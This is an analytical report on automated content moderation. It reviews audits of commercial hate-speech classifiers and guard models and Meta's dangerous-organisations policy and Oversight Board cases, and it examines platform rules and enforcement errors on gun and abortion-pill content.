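Hartmann and colleagues applied this to the texts that the services had misclassified in two of their data sets. In one, the words that contributed most to wrongful flags by OpenAI's service were "gay", "kill", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians". Of Google's 50 most influential words, 26 were names of identity groups. "Weapon" and "tax" also ranked near the top for Google, as one would expect from a service with categories for firearms and finance, although the researchers had tried to select only the scores that matched each data set's definition of hate.

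The services probably learned these associations from training data in which group names appear mostly in hateful texts. In HateXplain, one of the collections of posts in the audit, 85% of the sentences with a neutral word for a minority were labeled as hate. The companies don't publish enough about their own training data for outsiders to check whether it is similarly skewed.

### Hate without the usual words

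A service that relies on identity words will also miss hateful text that doesn't use them. For example, ToxiGen, a partly machine-written data set, includes the claim that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin, worded without a slur or the name of a race. The next table compares results on ToxiGen with results on Civil Comments, a collection of longer comments in which the hatred is mostly explicit. "Missed" is the share of hateful texts that the service did not flag.

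| Service | Civil Comments, wrongly flagged | Civil Comments, missed | ToxiGen, wrongly flagged | ToxiGen, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 7% | 52% |
| Google | 58% | 2% | 39% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 16% | 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 6% | 33% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 1% | 75% |

(OpenAI's 33% looks too low. The paper also gives the service an accuracy of 70% on the same balanced data, and that implies that it missed about 54%.)

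Perspective's 75% figure depends partly on the threshold the auditors chose. Perspective scores a randomly chosen hateful ToxiGen text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, but many of the hateful texts still score below that threshold.

Google's service, by contrast, flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, even though half of the 400 were harmless. It must therefore have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts, which suggests that in this set it did little more than detect that a text was about Jewish people.

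Hartmann and colleagues also sorted 928 wrongful flags and 1,086 misses by hand. Counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hatred and often quote it, made up between 6% and 9% of each service's wrongful flags. An invented example is "You say Muslims are dangerous, but that is false." Neutral sentences that named a group made up 6% of Perspective's wrongful flags and 27% of Microsoft's. Factual descriptions made up 35% of Google's. Coded hatred accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses, and insulting paraphrases of a group's name for another 8% to 15%.

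These figures are shares of the mistakes, so they don't show how likely a service is to flag a given piece of counter-speech. If counter-speech was rare in the data, a service could have flagged nearly all of it even though it made up only 9% of the mistakes. The coders who sorted the mistakes by hand also found some poor labels. They judged that between 2% and 13% of the supposedly wrongful flags were on texts that really were hateful, and they were unsure about another 9% to 17%. The published false-positive rates are therefore probably somewhat too high.

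Over-blocking and under-blocking both stem here from classifiers' reliance on group names. Changing the threshold reduces one but increases the other, while a classifier that relied less on group names could reduce both. Amazon's results on Civil Comments, with an error rate of 8% in each direction, show that a commercial service can detect explicit hatred reasonably well without flagging most harmless comments.

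### Guard models and training filters

Before training language models on enormous collections of web pages, developers use pretraining filters to remove pages that look toxic or sexual. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, an audit by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (June 2026), compared four such filters with three guard models: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which comes from an academic safety benchmark. It used sentences from 102,727 English web documents.

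One of the four filters removes any text that contains a word from a list of sexual words. Stranisci and colleagues measured its agreement with the guard models using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The list scored 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 with Llama Guard. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored only 0.60 with each other, so two models with billions of parameters each agreed with a crude word list almost as well as they agreed with each other. This may mean that the models rely partly on sexual words, but such words often appear in sexual texts, so a careful human reader would also agree with the list some of the time.

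In the audit, "Politically Sensitive Topics" made up 22.8% of Qwen3Guard's unsafe verdicts on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, second only to non-violent illegal acts at 24.0%. The auditors counted the model's middle verdict, "controversial", as unsafe. Each guard model issued between 3,921 and 10,800 unsafe verdicts on these sentences, so Qwen3Guard flagged roughly 900 to 2,500 of them as political, or less than 1% of all the sentences.

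The audit does not describe those political sentences, so it can't show how many were deliberate falsehoods, the only kind that Qwen3Guard's written definition covers. It quotes one political sentence that all three guard models flagged and all four filters passed. The sentence accuses the Democratic Party of letting in large numbers of foreigners, under the guise of asylum, to gain voters. One human annotator objected that removing it would mean a "loss of some political points of view". A single sentence taken from a web page gives a model little basis for classifying it as a deliberate falsehood.

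In a medical example that is easier to judge, Qwen3Guard gave the label "controversial" and the category "Unethical Acts" to a sentence explaining how doctors scrape a little skin off a wart to examine it. That category is loosely defined, but it is hard to see anything unethical in this procedure.

In the audit, two annotators, both linguistics students, read 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. This isn't a false-positive rate. Stranisci and colleagues oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are harder than average. They also asked whether a text should be removed from training data, given the drawbacks of keeping and of removing it, not whether it was harmless. One sentence marked for keeping was an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented, but a company that runs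 a chatbot for schools could reasonably block it.

The comparisons between groups have a similar weakness. They use only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they are weak evidence about ordinary text. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 44% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). Llama Guard flagged 96% of those that mentioned Central Americans, but the list of sexual words matched 99% of the same group. Many of these sentences may have come from pornography or escort advertisements that mention nationality, in which case the guard models were flagging the sexual content.

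### What disappears when only toxic posts go

A moderation service would change what people read about even if it defined toxicity purely by conduct and its classifier followed that definition perfectly, because some subjects provoke more abuse than others. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2026) measures the size of this change using 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of American users.

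They first turned each tweet into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. "The CEO resigned yesterday" lands near "The chief executive stepped down last night" and far from a sentence about a possum stealing a hamburger. They then removed the tweets that Perspective scored as toxic, and compared the cloud of points before and after with a measure called the Bhattacharyya distance. For two bell-shaped (normal) distributions the formula is:

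*D* = ⅛ (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) + ½ ln( det *Σ* / √(det *Σ*₁ · det *Σ*₂) )

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the average positions before and after the removal, *Σ*₁ and *Σ*₂ describe how widely the points are spread, and *Σ* is the average of those two. The first term grows when the average meaning shifts, and the second when the variety of meanings changes. Removing toxic tweets shifted the average meaning and reduced the variety. Removing the same number of tweets at random had no such effect.

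The raw distance is hard to interpret, so Habibi and colleagues offer two comparisons. With a toxicity threshold of 0.8, the change was about as large as the change from randomly deleting 4 of the 67 topics in the data. It was also about 20% of the largest change that removing the same number of tweets could cause.

To test whether deleting toxic tweets removes only abuse, Habibi and colleagues had a language model rewrite the tweets politely instead. In one, the writer swore at the more than 60 million Americans who had voted for something he considered racist, and the rewritten version ended with "I strongly disagree with you". Rewriting reduced the toxicity and distorted the discussion less than deletion did, so deletion must also have removed points that people could have made politely. The researchers also mathematically removed from the embeddings whatever tracked toxicity, and deleting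 the toxic tweets still changed what was left.

If the definition of toxicity is right, the deleted tweets were abusive and removing them was not over-blocking. But even an accurate filter can remove more of the discussion on some subjects than on others. The distance does not show whether a platform lost arguments for gun control, against it, or on both sides. The tweets had already passed through Twitter's own moderation, so the results describe the effect of additional filtering.

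The calculation also assumes that people keep writing the same things. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) drops that assumption in a theoretical model of a platform whose users dislike posts from the other political side. In the model, moderation that targets only toxicity, not ideology, can still discourage people from writing non-toxic posts, particularly people in the ideological minority. The model doesn't estimate how often this happens.

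Some evidence suggests that real moderation does less damage. Bocconi University's *Moderating without censuring* describes a study of Germany's NetzDG, a law that made large platforms remove illegal content such as incitement to hatred. The law reduced hate speech and hate crimes, and the study found no major disruption of political discourse. Web traffic suggested that the affected platforms gained users. These results are compatible with the earlier finding, because far less content is illegal in Germany than scores above 0.8 on Perspective, and a discussion's mix of subjects can change without the discussion being disrupted. Whether the law led to long-term self-censorship remains an open question.

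### Labels, groups and dates

These audits check flags against labels that don't record whether a text is lawful, so their results don't directly show how often lawful speech is flagged. Much hateful speech is lawful in the United States, so a text correctly labeled "hateful" may still be lawful, and the audits would count its removal as a success. Platforms are free to ban lawful abuse, but a rate for lawful speech would have to include it. Some texts labeled harmless may also be unlawful, such as the accusation against the senator, which could be defamatory.

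The tags for groups are imperfect too. For three of their data sets, Proebsting and colleagues tagged a text as being about a group if it contained any word from lists of slurs, slang and neutral terms. The lists for Black and Asian people include "teapot" and "pancake". When checked against human tags, the method was at least 93% accurate for every group, though high accuracy is easy for a group that few texts mention.

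The two commercial audits and the guard-model audit sorted texts by religion, race, gender, disability, sexuality or origin, but not by party or by position on guns or abortion. Stranisci and colleagues name political belief as a subject for future work. Strong reactions to "Muslim" make similar reactions to "NRA" or "Planned Parenthood" plausible, but a classifier might have learned quite different associations for political names. Researchers could test this by slightly adapting Hartmann and colleagues' method of swapping one word.

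The results also go out of date quickly. Hartmann and colleagues finished their audit in August 2024, and the OpenAI moderation model described in the company's 2026 information sheet has September 2024 in its name. The researchers repeated their first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results, which is some evidence of stability over that period but not over two years. For three of the five services, the companies did not disclose the model's date, so a customer who reads the audit today can't tell whether it describes the service they are paying for.

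## What happens to news and dissent under rules on dangerous organisations?

Meta keeps a secret list of organisations and people that it considers dangerous, and it removes posts that glorify or support them. The rule combines the two kinds of definition, since it covers both a subject (those on the list) and conduct (glorifying or supporting them). If "support" is defined so broadly that it includes almost any mention, the rule becomes subject-based in practice, and moderators will remove news about a group along with its propaganda.

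Much of the public evidence comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its policy recommendations.

### Who is on the list

Meta's published policy, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, has two tiers. Tier 1 covers terrorist groups, hate groups and criminal organisations such as drug cartels, and the perpetrators of mass shootings and other attacks that Meta designates. Tier 2 covers armed groups that fight soldiers or governments without deliberately targeting civilians, groups that prepare or advocate violence, and some groups that repeatedly engage in hateful conduct.

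| What a post does | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Glorifies the entity's violence or hate | Removed | Removed |
| Offers money or goods, or recruits | Removed | Removed |
| Passes on official statements or calls to action for the entity | Removed | Not covered |
| Claims to belong to the entity or to be it | Removed | Removed |
| Refers to the entity with unclear intent | May be removed | Not covered |

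Meta bases Tier 1 partly on the US government's lists of foreign terrorist organisations, "global terrorists" and drug kingpins. Meta's *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, updated in October 2026, describes its process as "agnostic to region or ideology". But a group can leave Meta's list only if it is on none of those three lists, has given up violence and hate, and is not a symbol of either. The US government can therefore keep a group on Meta's list even if Meta's staff conclude that the group has changed.

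Users can't look up who is listed. Meta says publishing the list would create legal and security risks and help the groups evade enforcement. A version of the list leaked in 2021, and Gizmodo reported that it had well over 4,000 entries. The Intercept, which obtained it, reported that the categories included militarised social movements as well as terrorism, hate and crime.

The latest revision in the policy's change log, which is undated, narrowed Tier 2. The earlier wording covered "violence-inducing conspiracy networks" and unofficial armed groups that promoted bringing weapons to a protest to intimidate people. The current wording drops the conspiracy networks and redefines the armed groups to require a goal of enforcing or disrupting the law through violence, a substantial step towards that goal on Meta's platforms, and several threats or incitements of serious violence. Fewer groups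 should qualify, so the policy should affect fewer posts about such groups.

### From "praise" to "glorification"

Meta has rewritten its rule on positive speech several times.

| Period | Positive speech that Meta removed | Posts with unclear intent |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2021 | "Support or praise", with no public definition | Quotations counted as support unless the user explained them |
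| From June 2021 | "Praise", including speaking positively about a Tier 1 entity | Meta "may" remove them |
| From December 2021 | No change | Meta removes them by default |
| From December 2023 | "Glorification" of violence or hate | Meta removes them by default, with an added ban on "unclear references" to Tier 1 |

The 2021 definition of praise had four parts: speaking positively about a listed entity, giving it a sense of achievement, justifying its harmful conduct, and aligning oneself with its ideology. Only the third necessarily concerned harmful conduct. The Intercept (2023) reported in August of that year that Meta had told staff it would replace "praise" with "glorification", four months before the public text changed. Meta later explained that people had told it the old definition was "too broad". (The company's advertising standard on the same subject still uses the word "praise"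 and applies the ban to every tier.)

Under the 2021 definition, a comment such as "The Taliban's new traffic rules have made Kabul's roads safer" was praise, because it speaks positively about a group that Meta placed in Tier 1. It is not glorification under the new definition, which covers defending or celebrating a group's violence or hate, or wishing to join it. But Meta's examples of unclear references include "positive references that do not glorify the designated entity's violence or hate", so a moderator who decided that the user's intent was unclear could still remove the comment. Although the new definition is much narrower, the ban on unclear references could still cover much of the speech it excludes.

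The policy exempts news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. News reporting includes posts that raise awareness of events involving listed groups, such as Meta's example of a headline about al-Shabab claiming responsibility for an attack. Neutral discussion includes facts, questions and commentary that express no positive judgement, so the traffic comment would not qualify. Condemnation includes criticism, disgust and mockery. Users may also discuss the human rights of listed people. In every case, users must make their intent clear.

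Meta therefore allows people, by design, to condemn a listed group but may not allow them to praise it. Few people would object to this if the group murders civilians, but it is more troubling if the group governs a country or if peace depends on negotiating with it.

### Three posts that Meta removed and restored

On 10 May 2021 the military wing of Hamas gave Israel until 6 p.m. to withdraw its soldiers from the Al-Aqsa Mosque and a nearby neighbourhood of Jerusalem. Al Jazeera's Arabic page reported the threat, and a Facebook user in Egypt shared the report with a one-word caption, "Ooh". The Oversight Board's *Shared Al Jazeera post* (2021) says that another user reported the post as terrorism and an Arabic-speaking moderator removed it. A routing error sent the appeal to a reviewer who did not speak Arabic. The reviewer had a machine translation and upheld the removal. Facebook barred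 the user in Egypt from posting for three days and from livestreaming for 30.

Facebook (now Meta) treated sharing a listed group's official communications as support, but exempted news reporting and neutral discussion. It restored the post after the Board took the case, accepting that the user's comment, "Ooh", was neutral. The Board found the moderators' mistake understandable. Facebook had previously treated quotations from listed people as support unless the user made a different intent explicit, which "Ooh" did not do.

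The Board reasoned that people generally have as much right to repost news as the media have to publish it. Al Jazeera's own post had stayed up and other outlets had carried the threat, so removing one copy did little to make anyone safer. Some members worried that the report gave almost no context and could help convey the threat. Any news exemption faces this difficulty, because a bare report of an ultimatum can contain the same words as the ultimatum. In this case the exemption protected Al Jazeera better than the Egyptian user who reposted its story. Al Jazeera's page was in a programme that gives prominent accounts an extra review before removal, and the user's account was not.

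The Board asked for criteria and examples to explain the exemptions. It also objected that Facebook "may" remove unclear posts without saying how it would decide. In December 2021 Meta made removal the default for unclear posts. It added the examples in August 2023, dropped them that December and restored them in February 2024.

The Board also asked for an independent study of possible bias in Arabic and Hebrew moderation. Meta (2024) describes a review by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility as partly a response. According to Meta (2023), the company agreed to carry out ten of the review's recommendations fully and four partly, declined one, and said it would assess six more.

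The second post concerned Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group on several governments' terrorist lists. He has been in a Turkish prison since 1999. In January 2021 an American Instagram user posted his picture and invited people to talk about ending his solitary confinement, through protests, legal action, hunger strikes, reading groups and memes. The post did not mention the PKK, endorse violence or call for his release. An automated system flagged it, and two moderators in turn judged it to be a call to support Öcalan and the PKK.

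While preparing its case for the Board, Facebook discovered that its own guidance from 2017 allowed this kind of discussion. It had failed to transfer the guidance to a new review system in 2018, so moderators worked largely without it for about three years. Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding the Support of Abdullah Öcalan* (2021) admitted the error and called prison conditions "often a legitimate topic for discussion", even for people associated with terrorist groups. The company said it could not work out how many other posts it had removed in that time.

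The Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* attributes the post's removal to the breadth of "support" as well as to the enforcement error of losing the guidance. It concludes that the post should have stayed up even without the guidance, because asking people to discuss a prisoner's treatment does not further the violent aims of his organisation. Because Facebook had kept the exception secret, users could not point out that moderators were ignoring it. The public policy now includes an exception for human rights discussion.

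Facebook refused the Board's request to check whether its classifiers had learned from these mistaken removals and to retrain them if necessary, saying that the missing guidance had not affected its automated systems. That may be true, particularly if there were few such posts. But Meta wrote in 2024 that it uses human reviewers' decisions to train and refine its classifiers, so a mistake repeated for three years could plausibly have entered the training data.

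In the third case, an Urdu-language daily newspaper in Hyderabad, India, posted in January 2022 that a Taliban spokesman had announced that schools and colleges for women and girls would reopen in March. They did not reopen as promised. A Facebook user started to report the post but never finished, but this still triggered a classifier, which sent the post to an Urdu-speaking moderator. The moderator removed it as praise of the Taliban, and a second one agreed. The post then entered a queue for correcting likely mistakes, but nobody looked at it. Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu speakers assigned to that queue, and its system had given other posts higher priority.

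In *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), the Oversight Board found that the exemption for reporting clearly applied, but it understood why both moderators had got it wrong. Meta's internal guidance counted a post as praise if it "makes people think more positively about" a listed group, and a factual report that the Taliban will let girls go to school could do that. The moderators had no definition of "reporting" to weigh against this test. The main cause was therefore the wording of the guidance, and better-trained moderators might have made the same mistake.

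Meta restored the post and cancelled the penalties, but the page's administrator had already lost access to some features for several days. In December 2023, Meta removed "speaking positively" from the policy. It had already made temporary exceptions for the Taliban, including one that let Afghanistan's interior ministry post about matters such as traffic regulations. These exceptions suggest Meta knew its general rule worked badly for a listed group that runs a country.

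The rule can also discourage criticism. The Board cites reports that opponents of the Taliban avoided naming the group on Facebook because they feared mistaken penalties. In a later opinion, it adds that people living under a listed group may phrase criticism respectfully for their own safety, and a moderator could mistake the respect for praise.

### Why one word caused so many removals

Until 2024, Meta removed any post it found that called a person it had designated as dangerous "shaheed", an Arabic word commonly translated as "martyr". Meta told the Oversight Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. In March 2024, the Board's *Referring to designated dangerous individuals as "Shaheed"*, an advisory opinion that Meta had requested, called for an end to this blanket ban.

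Part of the explanation is that the word is common and has several meanings. People use it for soldiers, accident victims and civilians killed in attacks, and it is also a first name and a surname. Many other languages have borrowed it. Meta nevertheless presumed the word was praise whenever it referred to a listed person, so any post that used it that way broke the rule, and the exemptions for news, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply.

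The Board gives the example of a resident who complains about the state of a local road. If the road's name includes "shaheed" and the name of a listed person, Meta would remove the complaint. It would also remove a government press release that used the word while confirming a listed person's death. The Board's third example is a post that mourns a victim of terrorism as "shaheed" and condemns the named attackers. That post broke no rule, but a moderator or classifier could easily remove it by mistake because the word appears beside a listed name. The blanket ban therefore caused over-blocking both through its wording and through the enforcement errors it encouraged.

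After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, the Board commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all used the word to describe Palestinian casualties without mentioning a listed person or group. The review is good evidence of the word's ordinary meaning but weaker evidence about the posts Meta's rule targeted, because the researchers could see only posts Meta had not removed, and most of those did not refer to anyone on the list.

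Meta had suggested six "signals of violence" that might justify removing a post that called a listed person "shaheed". The Board accepted two and narrowed a third:

- a picture of a weapon
- a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon, or advocacy of doing so
- a reference to an attack that Meta has designated

It rejected broader signals such as military language and references to looting. A post with one of the three signals could still be allowed as news, neutral discussion or condemnation, and Meta could remove any post that broke another rule. Under this proposal, Meta would leave up the complaint about the road but remove a photograph of the same man holding a rifle, captioned only with his name and "shaheed".

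Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* records the company's concern that moderators would struggle to tell whether a post with the word and a picture of an armed man was neutral discussion. Meta tested the new guidance on real posts from the main markets concerned, and in July 2024 it agreed to adopt the Board's approach in full. It wrote that initial results indicated that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful posts, but it gave no figures.

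Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse*, updated in August 2025, reports a finding by the Board's data team that the daily number of posts containing "shaheed" and viewed more than 50,000 times rose by 19.5% after the change. This is consistent with less over-blocking, but events in Gaza could also have increased use of the word. The figure does not show how many of the additional posts were news and how many praised attackers.

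Meta's public policy does not yet reflect the new practice. In 2024, Meta promised to add examples of unclear references, including some with the signals of violence. The text in force in October 2026 mentions neither the word nor the signals, and its only examples of unclear references are general descriptions such as "unclear humor".

### The case for a list

Lists are useful partly because governments already attach legal consequences to them. *Risk Mitigation in Applying Government Terrorist Designation Lists*, from GIFCT, an industry body that Meta helped to found, explains that an official listing gives a company a legal reason to act against a group's content. The European Union also requires platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour of an official order. But these duties do not fully explain the breadth of Meta's rule. The EU's regulation exempts material published for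 journalistic purposes, and several people who wrote to the Board about the Taliban case argued that US law does not require Meta to ban praise.

A list also allows a platform to react quickly. Meta immediately designated the October 2023 attacks as terrorism, so an existing rule covered posts that glorified them. Without a list, each moderator would have to decide whether an unfamiliar group or attack fell under the rule.

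Meta's argument from consistency is harder to assess. It told the Board that it prefers moderators not to infer a user's intent, because this reduces "subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". The concern is reasonable, since two labellers might read a phrase like "support for violence" very differently. But consistent decisions can still be wrong. In all three cases above, two reviewers agreed on a removal that Meta later reversed. Such agreement is expected among the Board's cases, because users normally have to appeal to Meta first, so it is little evidence of how common the pattern is overall. A rule that everyone applies identically can also burden some groups much more than others, as the ban on "shaheed" did with Arabic speakers and Muslims.

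The Board accepted that simple rules are sometimes justified at Meta's scale, but it rejected this one because it clearly restricted lawful speech without a clear benefit. It found no research showing that using "shaheed" for listed people causes violence, although individual cases link a desire for martyrdom with violent acts. Several Jewish and pro-Israel organisations disagreed with the Board. CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) warned that the looser rule could cause "serious digital and real-world harm" and urged Meta to put more resources into enforcing its ban on glorification. Neither side could measure the harm that the old rule had prevented. The Board's position is still more persuasive, because its proposal keeps the bans on glorification, recruitment and incitement, and Meta's own trial gave the company no reason to reject it.

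### The missing error rates

Nobody outside Meta can calculate how often it wrongly removes posts under this policy. In the Öcalan case, Facebook said it did not collect error rates for individual rules within the policy. It had separate figures for human and automated decisions but refused to give them to the Board. In 2024 Meta reported that it had begun measuring accuracy by type of violation, but it declined to publish its classifiers' results or any breakdown by language. SMEX, a digital-rights group, criticised the company's response as vague and called for it to publish both the list and any words it bans outright.

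Meta's published precision figures are global averages, so they can't fill this gap. On the page it updated in October 2026, Meta also acknowledges that technology "can't always distinguish glorification" from culturally specific criticism.

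## What happens to speech about guns, abortion and disease?

Platforms restrict posts about guns and medicines mainly to prevent illegal sales and injuries. Most of these rules apply to people who sell, give away or ask for these items, and as written they don't restrict political argument. But moderators and classifiers have removed World Health Organization advice on abortion pills and newspaper reports on drug prices. With Facebook's 2021 rule on the origin of Covid-19, the problem was the wording, which barred a claim that scientists had not yet settled.

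### Guns

YouTube's *Firearms policy* bans videos meant to sell guns or certain accessories, including through links to online shops. It also bans instructions for making guns, ammunition or homemade silencers, for converting a gun to automatic fire, and for removing some safety devices. Meta's *Restricted Goods and Services* lets established shops offer guns to users aged 21 or over, but generally bars private individuals from selling them, giving them away or asking for them.

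| Content | YouTube | Meta, unpaid posts |
|---|---|---|
| Speech against a gun ban | Allowed | Allowed |
| Recording of a shooting match | Allowed, but adults only if it shows automatic fire | Allowed |
| Live stream of the same match | Banned | Allowed |
| Shop's offer of a rifle | Banned | Allowed, viewers 21 and over |
| Favourable review of a rifle | Allowed without links to a seller | Adults only |
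| Instructions for 3D-printing a gun | Banned | Banned |
| Praise for such instructions | Allowed | Banned |

Both policies protect political argument. YouTube may make exceptions for campaign speeches, news footage and debates over government action, but not for sales or manufacturing instructions. Meta allows people to argue for changing the regulation of anything its policy covers. The invented court report about Parkland, which falls within Microsoft's violence category, breaks neither platform's rule.

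YouTube's restrictions on guns cover more than sales and instructions. Its ban on live streams applies to anyone who holds, handles or transports a gun on camera, even without firing it. A club could therefore post a recording of its gun-safety class but not broadcast the class live. One likely reason for the ban is that attackers have broadcast shootings, and nobody can review a live stream in advance.

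The other is Meta's ban on speaking positively about instructions for 3D-printing guns, which applies "regardless of context or poster". An invented example is "Gun-printing files are free speech, and Congress should protect them." This is advocacy, which the policy's introduction allows, but it also arguably speaks positively about the files. A post that called the same files a menace would break no rule. Meta's sections on prescription drugs, and even on heroin and cocaine, include a note allowing debate about legality, but its weapons section does not. If a moderator removed the example sentence, the policy's wording would be at fault. Meta dropped similar wording about "speaking positively" from its policy on dangerous organisations in 2023.

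Gun-rights complaints have concentrated on what YouTube's rule covers. When YouTube expanded the rule in 2018, the gun magazine Recoil complained that the company had not explained why, and GunsAmerica, a site for gun owners, urged readers to send the company polite comments. A spokeswoman called the change a routine update, according to BetaNews' *YouTube steps further into the political arena by introducing further restrictions*. The complaints have some basis in the rule's text, which bans videos that teach people to load their own ammunition at home, although Americans may lawfully do so. YouTube could reply that these videos are just as useful to people who are legally barred from owning guns.

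Gun-safety campaigners complain that the platforms don't enforce their rules. Fortune (2024) reported that YouTube had recommended videos of school shootings, and instructions for making guns fully automatic, to researchers' test accounts. Manhattan's district attorney accused the company of failing to enforce its policies, then welcomed the stricter rules it announced that June. But Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* describes a later test in which a search for "silencer" from a 14-year-old's account turned up a video of a handgun firing through a plastic bottle. The video had 26 million views. YouTube had failed to apply its written rule, which restricts such videos to adults.

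Sellers also find ways around the rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) described people who advertised holsters or gun cases on Facebook, which allowed such listings, and then sold guns by private message. A reporter who answered several listings for cases was offered a gun three times. This helps explain why a company might extend a firearms category to accessories that are harmless in themselves, as Google Cloud does with holsters.

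The same problem occurs in paid advertising. Meta's *Weapons, ammunition or explosives* policy bars advertisements that promote the sale or use of weapons, yet Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* found that Meta had approved one for an AR-15-style rifle. The seller told a commenter that it had left out the price because listing one would violate Facebook's policy.

### Abortion pills

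A medication abortion usually involves two prescription drugs, mifepristone and misoprostol. Meta's rule prohibits users from trying to buy, sell or trade prescription drugs and, in most cases, from giving them away or asking for them. It allows news, debate about the drugs' legality, and discussion of their scientific or medical merits. Meta confirmed in a February 2024 letter, reproduced in Amnesty International's *Obstacles to Autonomy* (2024), that unpaid posts may educate people about medication abortion and explain how to get the drugs legally.

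Facebook departed from this rule in June 2022, just after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. When one user posted "abortion pills can be mailed" as a test, Facebook flagged the post within seconds, removed it again when the user repeated it, and stopped the user from posting for 24 hours. An Associated Press reporter tested "If you send me your address, I will mail you abortion pills", which Facebook removed within a minute (Fortune, 2022). Only the reporter's post broke the rule, because the user had stated a fact without offering drugs. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged "some instances of incorrect enforcement" and said the company was correcting them.

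The reporter also offered to mail guns and cannabis, and Facebook left those posts up, according to TechYes. A few posts are weak evidence, but they suggest that Facebook's systems were more sensitive to abortion pills than to guns. The breadth of the definition can't explain that difference, because the same policy prohibited all three offers.

Amnesty International collected further cases up to March 2024:

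- Instagram removed a post by Ipas, a reproductive-health charity, that gave the World Health Organization's protocol for abortion with misoprostol. Meta's notice cited the sale of illegal or regulated goods.
- Instagram suspended Mayday Health, which teaches people about abortion pills, for five days under its guidelines on "guns, drugs, and other restricted goods".
- Instagram blurred a Planned Parenthood affiliate's guide to where abortion was legal, with a warning about graphic or violent content.
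- Facebook blocked a Texas abortion fund's post because it linked to a list of out-of-state clinics.

Meta acknowledged that its actions against Ipas and Mayday Health were errors, according to Jezebel's *At Least 6 Abortion Groups Say They're Getting Suspended or Flagged*. Instagram later lifted the warning on the Planned Parenthood post. All three cases look like clear misapplications, because the existing rules, applied correctly, would have protected the posts or accounts.

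In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) gathered nearly 100 more examples through its campaign "Stop Censoring Abortion". Pinsof (2025), writing for EFF, found that almost none had broken the platforms' stated rules. In one example, a health policy strategist posted on Threads, a Meta platform, about the shelf life of abortion pills and how to store them. Meta said in its notice that it did not let people buy, sell or exchange prescription drugs. Buckley (2025), also for EFF, reports that Meta cited this policy most often, but that it flagged some educational posts under its policy on dangerous organisations.

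Buckley warns users that platforms often flagged pictures of pills, direct links to pill providers, and combinations of words such as "abortion", "pill" and "mail". Real offers of drugs often contain the same things, so a classifier could learn to treat them as signs of a sale. This explanation fits the cases, but EFF could not inspect Meta's classifiers.

Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, also blamed implementation. She told the Associated Press (AP) that Meta had cut spending on moderation and had fewer people maintaining its automated models, which put even vaguely borderline posts at risk. The AP article, *Facebook, TikTok and even LinkedIn are censoring abortion content* (Ortutay, 2025), also quotes Meta's statement that neither its policies on medication abortion nor its enforcement of them had changed.

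### When the rule itself covers abortion

Advertising rules are broader than the rules for ordinary posts, and some removals that look like mistakes may follow from them. On the day of the 2022 US midterm elections, Plan C, which publishes information about abortion pills, posted a TikTok video urging "pro-abortion friends" to vote. TikTok banned the account for almost a month. It told reporters that the video was acceptable as an ordinary post, but that Plan C had tried to pay to promote it and the advertising policy excluded abortion services. The video promoted voting, so even that policy arguably did not cover it. In May 2024, however, TikTok told Amnesty International that it did "not allow advertised abortion content", which would exclude any advertisement about abortion, including this video.

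The case of Red River Women's Clinic in Minnesota is harder to classify. The clinic posted that it offered surgical and medication abortion, with a photograph of mifepristone, and Facebook suspended its account when it tried to turn the post into an advertisement. Meta allows advertisements for abortion services, but it requires written permission to promote prescription drugs, and only online pharmacies, telehealth providers and drug manufacturers are eligible. The clinic did not offer telehealth. A moderator who thought the photograph promoted the drug could therefore have rejected the advertisement under the written rule, though that would hardly justify suspending the account. The clinic won an appeal, soon lost the account again, and finally recovered it through a contact at Meta.

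Meta suspended the Instagram account of Emory University's reproductive-health research centre after a post explaining mifepristone. It rejected the centre's appeal and permanently deleted the account, then reversed the decision only after the centre reached somebody inside the company. Users without such connections get little help from an appeals system that misses an error like this.

In early 2025 Meta told the news agency AFP that Aid Access, Women Help Women and Plan C had been affected by a mixture of correct enforcement, over-enforcement and a technical bug, according to Bangkok Post's *Blurred posts, banned accounts*. As an example of correct enforcement, Meta cited its ban on selling drugs without proper certification. The 19th (2025) reported that Meta restored some of Aid Access's posts that January and took others down entirely. Meta's account is compatible with EFF's findings,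 because the groups may have posted both information and offers to sell drugs. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies to each removed post without seeing it.

In July 2026, *Ban na aborcję* (Szczerbiak, 2026) reported that five Polish reproductive-rights organisations had lost their Facebook profiles for several days. The largest had 500,000 followers.

### What the collections of cases can show

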